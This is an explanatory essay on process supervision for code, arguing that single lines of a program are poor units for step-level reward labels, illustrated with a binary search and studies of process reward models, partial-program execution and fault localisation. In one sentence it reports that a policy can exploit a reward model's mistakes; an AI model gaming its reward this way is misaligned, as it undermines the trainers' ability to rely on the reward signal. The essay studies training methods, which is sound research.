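# Why lines of a program are not natural reasoning steps for process supervision

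## Process supervision and how lines of code became steps

Process supervision is a way of training or checking a language model by judging the intermediate steps of its work, while outcome supervision judges only the finished result. The two became distinct once language models began to solve problems in writing. Given a word problem, a model writes some lines of working and then an answer, and a grader can mark the answer alone or the working as well. When the task is to write a program, the finished result is the program itself, and grading it usually means running it on test cases.

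Process supervision requires deciding what counts as a step. In mathematics, researchers have mostly used a line or a short paragraph of the written solution. Several groups who wanted the same kind of feedback for code likewise labeled every line of the program. This is easy to implement, and lines of code seem even more clearly delimited than lines of algebra. But a line of code often has no effect and expresses no claim without other lines around it, so it isn't obvious what labeling it "correct" would mean.

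### Marking the answer and marking the working

Outcome supervision is easy wherever a machine can check the answer, but it misses faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics to find the earliest error in solutions that language models had written. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set.

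A wrong answer is also uninformative, because it doesn't show where the solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) treat this as a credit assignment problem. They argue that it is worst on difficult problems, where most solutions contain an error somewhere and another negative label adds very little information.

Process supervision gives each piece of a solution, called a unit, a step label that is either binary (correct or incorrect) or graded. People can write step labels by hand, but not for every solution a model will produce, so researchers train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), on the labels they have. A PRM reads a problem and a solution and outputs a score for each unit, while an outcome reward model outputs one score for the whole solution.

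*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally defines a PRM as any function that takes a string of tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), cuts it at some positions, and pairs each piece with a number. An outcome reward model is the trivial case with a single piece. The definition doesn't restrict where the cuts fall, so even a function that cut every solution in the middle of a word would qualify. Any reason to prefer one unit over another has to come from outside the definition.

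PRMs have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a language model, called the policy, writes N solutions to one problem, the PRM ranks them, and the user keeps the top one. In reinforcement learning, the PRM's step scores serve as rewards, and training makes the policy more likely to produce continuations that received high rewards.

The choice of unit affects how solutions are ranked. To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues combine each solution's step scores into one number by multiplying them. Each score is the estimated probability that a step is correct, so the product estimates the probability that all of them are. If every unit scores 0.95, a solution divided into three units gets 0.86, while the same text divided into nine gets 0.63.

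### How the line became the step

Lines became steps as a formatting convention. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind, compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. It treated each solution as a sequence of steps separated by newlines, with the final answer in the last step. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 binary labels from 1,560 solutions. The two kinds of supervision led to nearly the same accuracy on final answers, but the team concluded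 that sound reasoning requires step-level feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

Half a year later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more labels and the competition problems of the MATH dataset. To make the steps easy to parse, they first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. They intended this training to teach only the format. Human labellers then marked each line positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the project they stopped at the first negative one. The resulting public dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels over 75,000 solutions. On 234 fresh exam questions in mathematics and science, best-of-100 selection reached 72.9% with the PRM and 63.8% with an outcome reward model. Models have long since outgrown these problems, but the format of one step per line has remained in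 use.

According to *PDCR* (2026), a paper on rewards for models that reason about images, the most common way to divide a model's reasoning into steps is still to start a new one at each line break or sentence end. *TRACES* (2026) found no consensus in the literature on what a reasoning step is, and chose delimiters because most people use them. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that such rules have had little explicit validation, but notes that large-scale human annotation in PRM800K suggests paragraph boundaries often match shifts between subgoals.

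That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the labellers of PRM800K didn't choose the boundaries between steps. They judged the output of a model that had been trained to write one step per line so that the steps would be easy to parse. Their work is useful evidence that people can judge a line of such text, but it is little evidence of where one step of reasoning ends and the next begins.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) provides better evidence. It classifies passages of reasoning traces by the kind of mental process they contain. When the traces are split at the models' own paragraph breaks, 82.2% of the pieces contain exactly one kind and about 16% contain two. On a subset of 100 traces, splitting at every sentence instead raised the share of single-process pieces from 73.2% to 89.0%, but also raised the number of pieces per trace from 112 to 182. So in prose,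 splitting at line breaks seems to be an easy and decent way to approximate units of thought, though an uneven one. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues found that some models broke their solutions into many short, incomplete pieces while others packed several ideas into one paragraph. They therefore deleted all the line breaks and had another language model insert new ones before any expert saw the text.

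A more pressing drawback of human labels was their cost. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes manual annotation by domain experts as difficult to scale, and Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues had already introduced an automated alternative in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate that potential, they take the solution up to and including the step, called a prefix, and have a model finish it N times (eight in their training data). They then compare each final answer with the known one. If *c* of the N answers are right, the soft label is *c*/N. The hard label is 1 if *c* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Both are sampled labels, meaning that they come from checking a policy's completions of the prefix.

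A sampled label depends on the policy as well as on the prefix. A prefix is completable if at least one continuation leads to a correct result, and its value for a particular policy is the probability that the policy reaches a correct result from it. The soft label estimates the value. The hard label is nearer to a test of whether the prefix is completable. One success shows that it is (leaving aside right answers from bad working), but eight failures may be bad luck. If the value is 0.2, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If the value is 0.05, the probability is about 66%, so a sound step by a weak model will usually get a zero.

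Most step labels still come from human judgement and sampling, as *LeanPRM* (2026) notes in presenting an alternative for mathematical proofs. Neither method specifies where one step ends and the next begins. Sampling can score any prefix of a text, which made it easy to apply to other kinds of text.

### The same recipe for programs

For code, the place of the answer key goes to unit tests, small checks that run a program on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. The tests stand in for the specification, the statement of what the whole program must do. Here is a specification of the kind that beginners meet early: given an array *a* of numbers in ascending order and a number *x*, return the first index whose element is at least *x*, or the array's length if there is none. Indices start at 0. A binary search in Python does the job in nine lines:

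```
1  def first_at_least(a, x):
2      lo, hi = 0, len(a)
3      while lo < hi:
4          mid = (lo + hi) // 2
5          if a[mid] < x:
6              lo = mid + 1
7          else:
8              hi = mid
9      return lo
```

The variables `lo` and `hi` mark the part of the array still to be searched. This part runs from `lo` up to but not including `hi`, which is why programmers call this version half-open. Whenever execution reaches line 3, every element before `lo` is smaller than *x*, and every element from `hi` onwards is at least *x*. This is an invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches a certain point. It holds at the start because there are no elements before index 0 and none from the array's length onwards.

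Line 4 picks an index near the middle of the undecided part, rounding down, and line 5 compares the element there with *x*. The array is in ascending order, so if that element is too small, everything before it is too, and line 6 moves `lo` just past it. Otherwise that element and everything after it are large enough, and line 8 moves `hi` down to it. Either way the undecided part shrinks. When `lo` and `hi` meet, nothing remains undecided, and `lo` is the answer.

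With *a* = [2, 5, 5, 9] and *x* = 5, the pair (`lo`, `hi`) goes from (0, 4) to (0, 2), then (0, 1), then (1, 1), and the function returns 1, the index of the first 5. With *x* = 10, it goes from (0, 4) to (3, 4) to (4, 4), and the function returns 4, the array's length. A function's contract is what it may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its output. This function's contract assumes that the array is in ascending order, and if it isn't, the result may be wrong.

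The two runs just described would make reasonable unit tests, and they also show how tests can fall short of a specification. If line 5 used `<=` instead of `<`, the program would still return 4 for *x* = 10, but it would return 3 for *x* = 5. Someone who tested only *x* = 10 would accept a wrong program. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python problems with three tests each. Some programs with a faulty line passed all three tests, so the team had to add more. The usual measure of success is pass@1, the share of problems that a single submitted program solves. If a model writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them pass the tests, the estimate for that problem is *c*/*n*, which is then averaged over all problems.

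Tests can grade any finished program, so sampled labels seem well suited to code. *Let's reward step by step* (Ma et al., 2023) was an early extension of step-level reward models from mathematics to programming, with automatically generated labels. In *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) used the completion method on two sets of mathematics problems and on MBPP, letting the model finish each prefix several times and recording the share of correct results. They define a step only in a parenthesis, for both mathematics and code: "we treat each line in a solution as an individual step". By that count, an MBPP program had about 7 steps on average, a grade-school solution 4.5 and a MATH solution 11.

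In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that the ordinary test-based reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so a model whose programs all fail learns nothing from it. They therefore train a PRM that gives a reward at the end of each line. To label a prefix, they let the policy complete it up to 20 times and count it as correct if any of the resulting programs passes. Instead of sampling completions, Ye and colleagues split a known correct program at its line breaks and label each line as positive. A second model then rewrites one line at a time, and the label of the rewritten line depends on whether the program around it still passes its tests. Both groups report gains over outcome supervision, but denser feedback of almost any sort can produce gains, so these results don't by themselves show that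 lines are the right steps to supervise.

Dai and colleagues' reason for working at this level is that human programmers whose code fails look for the faulty part and repair it rather than start again. This is a good argument for feedback finer than a verdict on the whole program, but it supports labels on functions or edits just as well. In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) write that mathematical solutions fall into explicit steps while code has no obvious counterpart, and that treating every line as a step can leave a long program with hundreds of steps, each of which takes computation to score.

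### What a unit has to offer

A label is informative only if the unit it applies to meets certain conditions. The papers on mathematics mostly assume these conditions, though traces of them appear in the labelling instructions.

A good unit contains a decision, meaning a point where the writer could have put something else and it would have mattered. "Subtract the rolls already sold" meets this test, but "Let us continue" does not. Lightman and colleagues reserved the positive label for steps that are correct and also make progress. In an early phase of their project, they had found solutions stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but not very useful. *StepWiser* (2025), which treats the definition of a step as a key difficulty, similarly requires each chunk of reasoning to serve a single clear objective.

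A reasoning step's correctness is also settled when the step is written. "7 × 8 = 54" is wrong whatever follows it, so a labeller can judge it without reading further. If the verdict depended on later text, the label would apply to a longer passage rather than to the step.

A person or program must also be able to check the step. A calculator can check "48 / 6 = 8". "The remaining cases are similar" may be true, but checking it means working through those cases.

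Finally, when the whole fails, it should be possible to trace the failure to a unit. If a bill's total is wrong, for example, someone can find the item with a misplaced decimal point, correct it, and add the items again to get the right total. This condition matters most for learning, and Lightman and colleagues credit it for the strong performance of process supervision. A label on the wrong unit may be worse than no label, since training would then push the policy away from something harmless.

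### Where mathematics fits and where it doesn't

Routine arithmetic meets all four conditions as well as almost any task. For example, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 45 rolls, and sells the rest at 2 euros apiece. How much do the remaining rolls bring in?

- 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
- 72 − 45 = 27 rolls left.
- 27 × 2 = 54 euros.

Each line is a choice of an operation and the numbers to apply it to. Given the problem and the lines above it, each line is right or wrong on its own, and a child can check it. If the middle line had given 37 instead of 27, the last line would be 37 × 2 = 74, and the answer would be wrong. A checker reading from the top would find the error in the middle line, change 37 to 27, redo the last line and get 54.

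A step like "37 × 2 = 74" is still hard to label when it comes after an earlier error, because the multiplication is correct but the result is useless. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues regard the correctness of steps after the first error as ambiguous for this reason, so they ask only for the earliest error to be identified. Lightman and colleagues also supervise only up to the first error. This rule works well when later lines build on earlier ones in a single chain.

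A good deal of mathematics is harder to judge step by step. A line such as "We argue by induction on *n*" makes about the largest decision in the proof, but it is neither true nor false, and whether it was a good choice becomes clear only when the induction succeeds or gets stuck. Lightman and colleagues can label a poor but technically valid suggestion "neutral", which lets them put off deciding whether neutral is good or bad until they use the scores. The experts who annotated *ProcessBench* hesitated over individual steps when they weren't sure of the right approach to the problem, even though nobody had asked them to solve it, so the team gave them reference solutions. The team still had to discard about 30% of the solutions being annotated, because no three of up to five experts agreed on the location of the first error.

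Definitions have no truth value either. One of the sample solutions in *Let's Verify Step by Step* concerns a fraction and opens with "Let's call the numerator x," which leaves nothing to check. A bad choice of variable can still make the algebra much harder, but this only becomes clear later. Even in elementary logic, whether an assumption is acceptable can depend on a line that hasn't been written yet. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, a proof that A implies (B implies A) for any statements A and B. The proof assumes A on its first line and B on its second. The third line repeats A, as the first line allows, and the fourth concludes that B implies A. Taken alone, the second line asserts B without grounds, but it is acceptable because the fourth line discharges the assumption.

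Retractions cause a different problem, because a step can be wrong without leading to a wrong answer. Suppose a model solving for that numerator arrives at −*x* = −14, writes "so *x* = −14", and then adds "wait, the signs cancel, *x* = 14". The statement "so *x* = −14" was verifiably wrong when written, but the model then corrected it. Labelling methods treat this case differently. Under the rule of Uesato and colleagues, the slip is a major mistake, and every later line counts as incorrect, including the correction. The sampling method of *Math-Shepherd* may give the slip a high score if the model usually notices and corrects such mistakes. These cases are no longer rare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes self-correction within a chain of reasoning as a habit that models learn under outcome-only rewards, and argues that step-by-step rewards could have prevented it from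 forming.

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in developing its reasoning model R1 but gave them up, partly because of similar worries. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) repeats the reasons given in the company's technical report: fine-grained steps are hard to define, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and the policy can exploit the mistakes of the reward model, which also needs retraining. The first two reasons are about using the step as a unit, and they concern reasoning in general, not code in particular.

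Calculation therefore has natural steps, but mathematics as a whole does not, so a simple contrast between mathematics and programming is too broad. Much of the work in GSM8K and MATH problems is calculation. Treating each line as a step worked there because the solutions were mostly sequences of lines that each give a finished result.

### Nested and interdependent

Programs depart from that pattern far more often. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) single out code as a domain where splitting at line breaks conflicts badly with the structure of the reasoning. They observe that a new line in a mathematical derivation often coincides with a logical advance, whereas programming logic is "inherently nested and interdependent". They don't test this claim experimentally, but the binary search illustrates it. Lines 4 to 8 sit inside a loop, and lines 6 and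 8 sit inside the two branches of a condition, so a single line may execute several times in a run, or never. And `hi = mid` on line 8 is correct only because of what line 2 made `hi` stand for.

According to their survey, evaluating every line adds noise and breaks syntactic context, while evaluating once per function reduces the dense feedback that PRMs were meant to provide. In their view, the field has no principled way to tell where a logical thought begins and ends, so a PRM may penalize sound work because it was cut at an awkward place. For future work, they suggest models that learn to mark their own step boundaries, or PRMs that score at several scales at once, with small rewards for line-level syntax and larger ones for the logic of a block. Awkward cuts are already easy to produce. For example, truncating the binary search after line 5 leaves a Python syntax error, although none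 of the five lines contains a mistake.

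## What an unfinished program can be tested on

A program can fail just because it is unfinished, as the binary search does when it stops after line 5. Asking whether a prefix "works" therefore mixes four properties that are better considered separately.

A prefix parses if it follows the grammar of the language. It passes a type check if its operations also suit the types of values they receive, which rules out dividing a list by a word. It runs if a computer can execute it to the end on a given input. It is testable if running it produces a result to compare with the one the specification requires. In Rust, whose compiler rejects code that fails the type check, each of these properties requires the one before it. Python programs run without a type check unless the programmer uses a separate tool.

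### Cutting the binary search after each line

The table below shows what happens when the binary search is cut off after each of its nine lines. For the runs, the function receives the array [2, 5, 5, 9] with *x* = 5 and then with *x* = 10, as before. The type check assumes that line 1 also declares an integer return type. An ordinary type checker would reject every prefix that ends before line 9 because it lacks a return statement. The table leaves out that error because it only concerns text still to come.

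| Last line written | Parses | Passes a type check | Runs | Testable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 `def first_at_least(a, x):` | no | no | no | no |
| 2 `lo, hi = 0, len(a)` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 `while lo < hi:` | no | no | no | no |
| 4 `mid = (lo + hi) // 2` | yes | yes | never stops | no |
| 5 `if a[mid] < x:` | no | no | no | no |
| 6 `lo = mid + 1` | yes | yes | stops for *x* = 10 but not for *x* = 5 | no |
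| 7 `else:` | no | no | no | no |
| 8 `hi = mid` | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 9 `return lo` | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In this example, a prefix parses unless its last line ends in a colon, because Python requires an indented block after one. A reward for parsing would penalize lines 1, 3, 5 and 7 of a correct program without teaching the model anything about searching.

The runs are more misleading. With only the first four lines written, the program loops forever because nothing changes `lo` or `hi`. With the first six, the search for 10 finishes because every comparison sends it to the right, but the search for 5 needs the other branch at its first comparison, and that branch isn't written yet. So a prefix can hang even though every line in it is correct, and its text doesn't show whether the programmer left the missing branch out on purpose or was about to write it.

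The last column is "no" until the end because the function has no output to test until it returns. A Python function that stops without a return statement returns the special value `None`. A test with an expected output of 1 will fail on `None`, but it would fail in the same way if line 5 contained the faulty `<=`, so the result doesn't show whether the lines written so far are correct. This is why Dai and colleagues had to let the policy finish each prefix before they could run any tests. If the function opened by returning 0 for an empty array, a test with an empty array would be meaningful from that line on, but only for that case. Most functions do most of their work before they produce any output.

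### Scripts, notebooks and tool calls

Some code is outside any function. In a data-analysis script that loads a file, filters a table and draws a chart, each statement can run as soon as it is complete. Programmers usually work this way in notebooks, writing a cell, running it and looking at the output before going on.

*Executing as You Generate* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save time. A language model normally never rewrites a token it has produced, so the paper's system, EAGER, sends each complete top-level statement to the Python interpreter while the model is still writing the next one. EAGER holds function definitions back until a later statement is ready to run, because they compute nothing observable on their own. The whole binary search would therefore be one chunk, and it would produce no observable result until it was called. EAGER also doesn't run code early if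 it touches files or the network, because a statement could then delete something before the rest of the program showed whether it should be deleted.

On three data analysis and plotting benchmarks, runtime errors occurred at a median of about 35% of the way through the code. When EAGER stopped the model at the error and asked it to continue from there, all seven models resolved a larger share of errors than when they finished the faulty program first, by 2.1 to 44.3 percentage points. "Resolved" means only that the original error didn't recur. On a fourth benchmark, which requires code for a particular version of a library, four of the seven models did worse after an early stop. Sun and colleagues attribute this to losing the code after the error, which often showed the model's planned use of the library. So even when a prefix runs, the code after it can contain evidence about a mistake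 in the prefix.

Chains of tool calls are the clearest case of steps that run, and researchers have already applied process supervision to them. In *CodeTool* (2025), Lu, Ye and colleagues have a model answer a user's request by writing a short piece of Python at each step, usually to call an outside service, and reading the response before it writes the next piece. The model proposes several candidates for each step, and the system keeps the one with the highest sum of two rewards. The "on-the-spot" reward is 1 if the code executes and 0 if it doesn't. The "latent" reward comes from a PRM trained on sampled continuations, which estimates the share of continuations from that step that succeed, with a deduction for long paths.

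Lu and colleagues describe executability as "a necessary condition" for being on a correct path, which is about right, although they also write as if the same reward showed that the step was correct. Their own ablations separate the two. With both rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.75 on average for solving the requests, as judged by GPT-4. Without the on-the-spot reward the score fell to 65.99, and the share of steps that executed fell from 86.9% to 69.5%. Without the latent reward the share of steps that executed hardly moved, at 85.3%, but the score fell to 65.41. The model went on writing code that ran and solved fewer requests with it. (On two of the six groups of requests, dropping the latent reward actually helped, perhaps because those requests were simple enough for any working call to do.)

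*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction in its labels for programs that answer questions about images. The team generated small programs block by block and ran them. Each block got separate labels for whether it runs, whether its logic passes format checks and hand-written test cases, and whether other models confirm the values that its image-recognition functions return. A block that misidentifies an animal can still run. The team then rewrote the blocks as reasoning steps in prose and trained reward models to predict the labels. The best one was right 92.3% of the time about running, 61.0% about logic and 58.9% about the returned values. Part of that gap may come from how common each label is, but it suggests that whether a step runs is easier to judge than its logic or returned values.

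### Giving a meaning to the missing part

An unfinished function can be tested only if something stands in for the missing code. Programming-language researchers worked on this problem long before anyone wanted step labels, and their methods differ in what an observer can learn from them.

Type checking works best on unfinished programs. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) check Rust programs while a model is writing them. Their tool closes open brackets, fills in missing expressions with placeholders that fit any type, and passes the result to the ordinary Rust compiler. They prioritize never rejecting a prefix that could still grow into a program that compiles, even if some hopeless prefixes get through for a while. The tool therefore has to suppress certain errors, such as a call to an undefined function, because the definition may come later in the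 file.

They replayed 961 files with compiler errors through the tool. The median report came 3 lines after the place where the compiler would eventually locate the error, compared with 14 lines for a version that checked only completed functions and 89 for waiting until the file was finished. In the slowest quarter, 90.5% of the errors involved names, methods or functions that later code might still have supplied, so even a type error can't always be confirmed when the line containing it is written.

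Across seven models and two tasks, the early reports reduced the share of outputs that failed to compile from 20.7% with ordinary compiler feedback to 13.1%. But code that compiles can still be wrong. When GPT-5.3 Codex translated C libraries into Rust with this help, only 1.8% of its outputs failed to compile, but more than a third compiled and were still wrong, leaving 61.8% that passed their tests.

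Running an arbitrary fragment requires making up more, because the code before it may be missing too. *AgentExecutor* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to fill in what is missing by installing libraries, creating files and writing opening lines that give undefined variables a value. If a fragment trims a slash from the end of a web path, the agents supply a path such as "/static/". With one set of invented surroundings per fragment, the system executes on average 94% of the lines in snippets from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and 90% of those in functions from open-source projects. The outputs can't be judged right or wrong, because nobody has said what the fragment is for, and the invented inputs may be ones it would never receive.

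A typed hole instead explicitly marks where an expression is missing. *Live Functional Programming with Typed Holes* (Omar, Voysey and colleagues, 2018) describes Hazel, a programming environment that continues evaluation around holes. In its example, a teacher computing weighted averages of grades has written `30.0*hw +` and nothing after the plus sign. An ordinary language would report a syntax error, but Hazel inserts a hole and computes what it can, so the results for three students are 2640.0, 2280.0 and 2790.0, each plus a hole. From these results, the teacher sees at once that the constant should have been 0.30.

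Hazel also records the values of the variables at each hole. The same idea would improve the table above. With a hole in place of the missing branch after line 6, the search for 5 would stop at the hole instead of running forever. It would show `lo` = 0, `hi` = 4 and `mid` = 2, which someone about to write line 8 would want to know. Still, Hazel didn't find the teacher's mistake, because 2640 is the correct product of 30 and 88. It looked wrong only to someone who knew that grades run from 0 to 100.

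An abstract value stands for every result an unfinished program might still produce, and it can sometimes show that the program will never meet its specification. *Representing Partial Programs with Blended Abstract Semantics* (Nye, Pu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of searching for an arithmetic expression that turns 3 into 7 and 5 into 11. One candidate is `HOLE * 2`. Its abstract value is "even number", because the result is even whatever fills the hole. Both required results are odd, so the search can drop this candidate without completing it.

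But this depends on the order in which the search builds the expression. Here the search has already placed the multiplication by 2, which is the last operation the program will perform. A function written line by line usually has its return statement at the bottom. After line 8 of the binary search, the output is still a hole with nothing around it. It could be anything, so no test can rule the prefix out.

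Abstract values written by hand also let through many programs that cannot succeed, though they never reject one that could. Nye and colleagues therefore run the finished parts of a program normally and represent the unfinished parts with vectors that a neural network learns. Another network estimates the chance of success from this mixture, which they call blended semantics. In a task of building towers from blocks, the estimate kept about as many promising programs as a hand-written abstract interpreter and rejected more of the bad ones. But the network was trained on whether the policy's own attempts succeeded, so it estimates the prefix's value for that policy and lacks the certainty of the argument about even numbers.

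The most direct way to test an unfinished program is to guess the rest of it. In *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation*, Lavon, Katz and Wolf (2025) sample a few candidates for the next two to eight lines every time the model finishes a line. If a candidate doesn't parse, they add `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing, and if it still doesn't parse, they delete lines from the end until it does. They then run every candidate on the task's test inputs and add the traces to the prompt. These show which lines ran, what values the variables held, what the program returned and any crashes, but the prompt doesn't include which runs passed. The next tokens are chosen by comparing the model's predictions with and without the traces.

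On MBPP, the set of short Python problems from the previous section, this raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-V3 from 82.8% to 96.6%. That somewhat overstates the benefit, because the method tries up to 192 combinations of settings per problem and stops at the first program that passes the tests. On a version of MBPP with more and harder tests, the gain was smaller, from 64.8% to 73.0%. In an ablation with a much smaller model, the full method reached 83.2%, against 49.4% for the model alone, but it reached only 58.2% with a single guessed continuation instead of several. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from running different possible continuations. Lavon and colleagues always execute the prefix plus a guess, so if the guess reaches a return statement and the output is wrong, the fault may lie in either the prefix or the guess.

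### What a trace leaves open

Even if all these tools worked perfectly and an observer could watch any prefix run on any input, the observer might not be able to tell from the trace whether the prefix contains a mistake. For example, suppose the binary search after line 8, with the faulty `<=` on line 5, searches [2, 5, 5, 9] for 5. The pair (`lo`, `hi`) goes from (0, 4) to (3, 4) to (3, 3), where the loop ends. With the correct `<`, as in the earlier run, the loop ends at (1, 1). Neither run crashes, and in both the undecided part shrinks at every pass.

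Neither version is a mistake in itself. The version with `<=` finds the first element greater than *x*, while the specification requires the first element that is at least *x*. Python's standard library includes both searches because programmers need both. The same line, with the same trace, is right under one specification and wrong under the other. The tests can't yet show which version is right, because they check what the finished function returns, and the unfinished function returns nothing.

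Half of the loop's invariant, that every element before `lo` is smaller than *x* at line 3, would be enough to decide whether `<=` is correct. With `<=`, the first pass through the loop sets `lo` to 3, but the element at index 1 is 5, which isn't smaller than 5. This reveals the error after one pass, without a return statement or a guess at how the program ends. A prefix can be tested once someone states what should hold at the point where it stops. Neither unit tests nor the program text contain such statements, so whoever labels the line has to get them from somewhere else.

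## Why a line is correct only relative to later code

The Python line `x = 4` is an instruction to store 4 under the name `x`, so it is neither true nor false, unlike the statement "*x* equals 4". Running the line makes that statement true, whatever was the case before. The difference is clearer in `x = x + 1`, which is an ordinary instruction but is false for every number when read as an equation. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) describes assignment as the most characteristic feature of programming a computer, and the one that most clearly distinguishes programming from other branches of mathematics.

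A labeller who marks `x = 4` as correct presumably means that the line does what the program needs at that point, since an instruction can't be true or false. To judge that, the labeller has to know what the rest of the program will do with `x`, but when a model has only just written the line, the rest hasn't been written. A labeller can judge "7 × 8 = 54" just by knowing how to multiply. Mathematics has instructions too, such as "Let's call the numerator x", but they are a small minority of the lines in a routine calculation, whereas almost every line of a program is one.

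### Two starting values and two loops

The binary search shows how much this matters. In the version given earlier, the undecided part of the array runs from `lo` up to but not including `hi`. Many programmers prefer a closed interval, which includes `hi`. The search then starts with `hi` at `len(a) - 1`, the index of the last element, and the loop changes in two places:

```
3      while lo <= hi:
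4          mid = (lo + hi) // 2
5          if a[mid] < x:
6              lo = mid + 1
7          else:
8              hi = mid - 1
9      return lo
```

Line 3 now has `<=` because one element is still undecided when `lo` and `hi` are equal. Line 8 moves `hi` to just before `mid` because the element at `mid` is no longer undecided. Both versions are correct, but a programmer can also combine either starting value with either loop. Here is what the four programs do with *a* = [1, 3, 5] and *x* = 7, where the right answer is 3, the array's length:

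| Line 2 sets `hi` to | Half-open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| `len(a)`, here 3 | returns 3 (correct) | reads past the end of the array and crashes |
| `len(a) - 1`, here 2 | returns 2 (wrong) | returns 3 (correct) |

When the half-open loop starts with `hi` at 2, the pair (`lo`, `hi`) goes from (0, 2) to (2, 2), and the search stops without checking the 5 at index 2. When the closed loop starts with `hi` at 3, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (2, 3) to (3, 3). The loop continues because `lo` equals `hi`, and line 5 then reads `a[3]`, which doesn't exist.

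Each starting value and each loop appears verbatim in a correct program. Whether `lo, hi = 0, len(a) - 1` is correct depends on lines 3 and 8, which come later. Tests may not reveal a mismatch. On a non-empty array, both broken programs fail only if every element is smaller than *x*, so all four programs could pass a test suite that never searches for such an *x*.

One possible remedy is to judge a program's lines once it is finished, with the later code in view. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes a reward model of roughly this kind, BiPRM, which reads a solution from right to left as well as left to right so that later steps can help assess earlier ones. This would reveal that the two halves of a broken search don't match, but not which half is wrong.

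Take the program that returns 2. Changing line 2 to `len(a)` repairs it, and so does changing lines 3 and 8 to their closed form. A labeller might prefer the smaller repair and blame line 2, but changing line 9 alone also works:

```
9      return lo if lo == len(a) or a[lo] >= x else lo + 1
```

This is clumsy, but it meets the specification. The program that crashes can also be fixed by changing a single line, either by starting from `len(a) - 1` in line 2 or by adding `and lo < len(a)` to the condition in line 3.

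### Faults without a unique location

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to define a fault. *Detecting Faults vs. Revealing Failures*, by Ayad, AlBlwi and Mili, distinguishes faults from failures. A failure occurs when a program's output for some input violates the specification, and anyone can observe it and usually repeat it. A fault is a hypothesis about what caused the failure. An IEEE standard defines a software fault as "an incorrect step, process or data definition in a computer program". Ayad and colleagues object that this definition presupposes an independent specification of what is correct at every location in the program. A system that labels every line "correct" or "incorrect" presupposes the same thing.

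They also point out that calling one part faulty usually means assuming the other parts are not in question. In the search that returns 2, someone who blames line 2 has assumed the loop is right. Mili, Frias and Jaoua (2014) conclude more generally in *On faults and faulty programs* that neither the location nor the number of faults in a program is unique, because an incorrect program can have many different corrections.

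A more careful definition uses relative correctness, which compares two programs by the inputs they handle as the specification requires. One program is strictly more correct than another if it correctly handles every input the other does and at least one more. *Correctness and Relative Correctness* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2015) defines a fault as a feature of a program for which some alternative would make the program more correct.

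The program that returns 2 mishandles the non-empty arrays whose elements are all smaller than *x*. Replacing line 2 fixes those cases, and so does replacing line 9, or replacing lines 3 and 8 together. Line 2, line 9, and the pair of lines 3 and 8 therefore each count as a fault, but any one of these repairs leaves nothing to fix. This is an example of what Ayad and colleagues call a bookkeeping problem, in which repairing one of *N* faults doesn't necessarily leave *N* − 1.

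This seems the right way to think about faults, but it gives a labeller several places to put one negative mark. It also applies only to whole programs. A prefix that hasn't returned anything handles no inputs, so there is nothing to compare.

A reference solution doesn't settle where the error is either. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) includes an experiment in which models repair their own programs that fail tests. It rejects aligning each failing program with the reference solution to find the errors, because the reference is only one of many correct programs and the alignment marks most of the failing program as different.

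Ye and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by starting from a known correct program and rewriting one line. This lets them assume the other lines are correct and attribute any new failure to the rewritten one. We can't make that assumption about a wrong program that a model has written from scratch.

### When a prefix is beyond rescue

A label could record whether a prefix of the program is completable, rather than where the fault is. A prefix is completable if at least one continuation turns it into a program that meets the specification. Dai and colleagues describe their labels in nearly these terms, asking whether the policy's code so far can be extended "by any means" into a program that passes all the tests.

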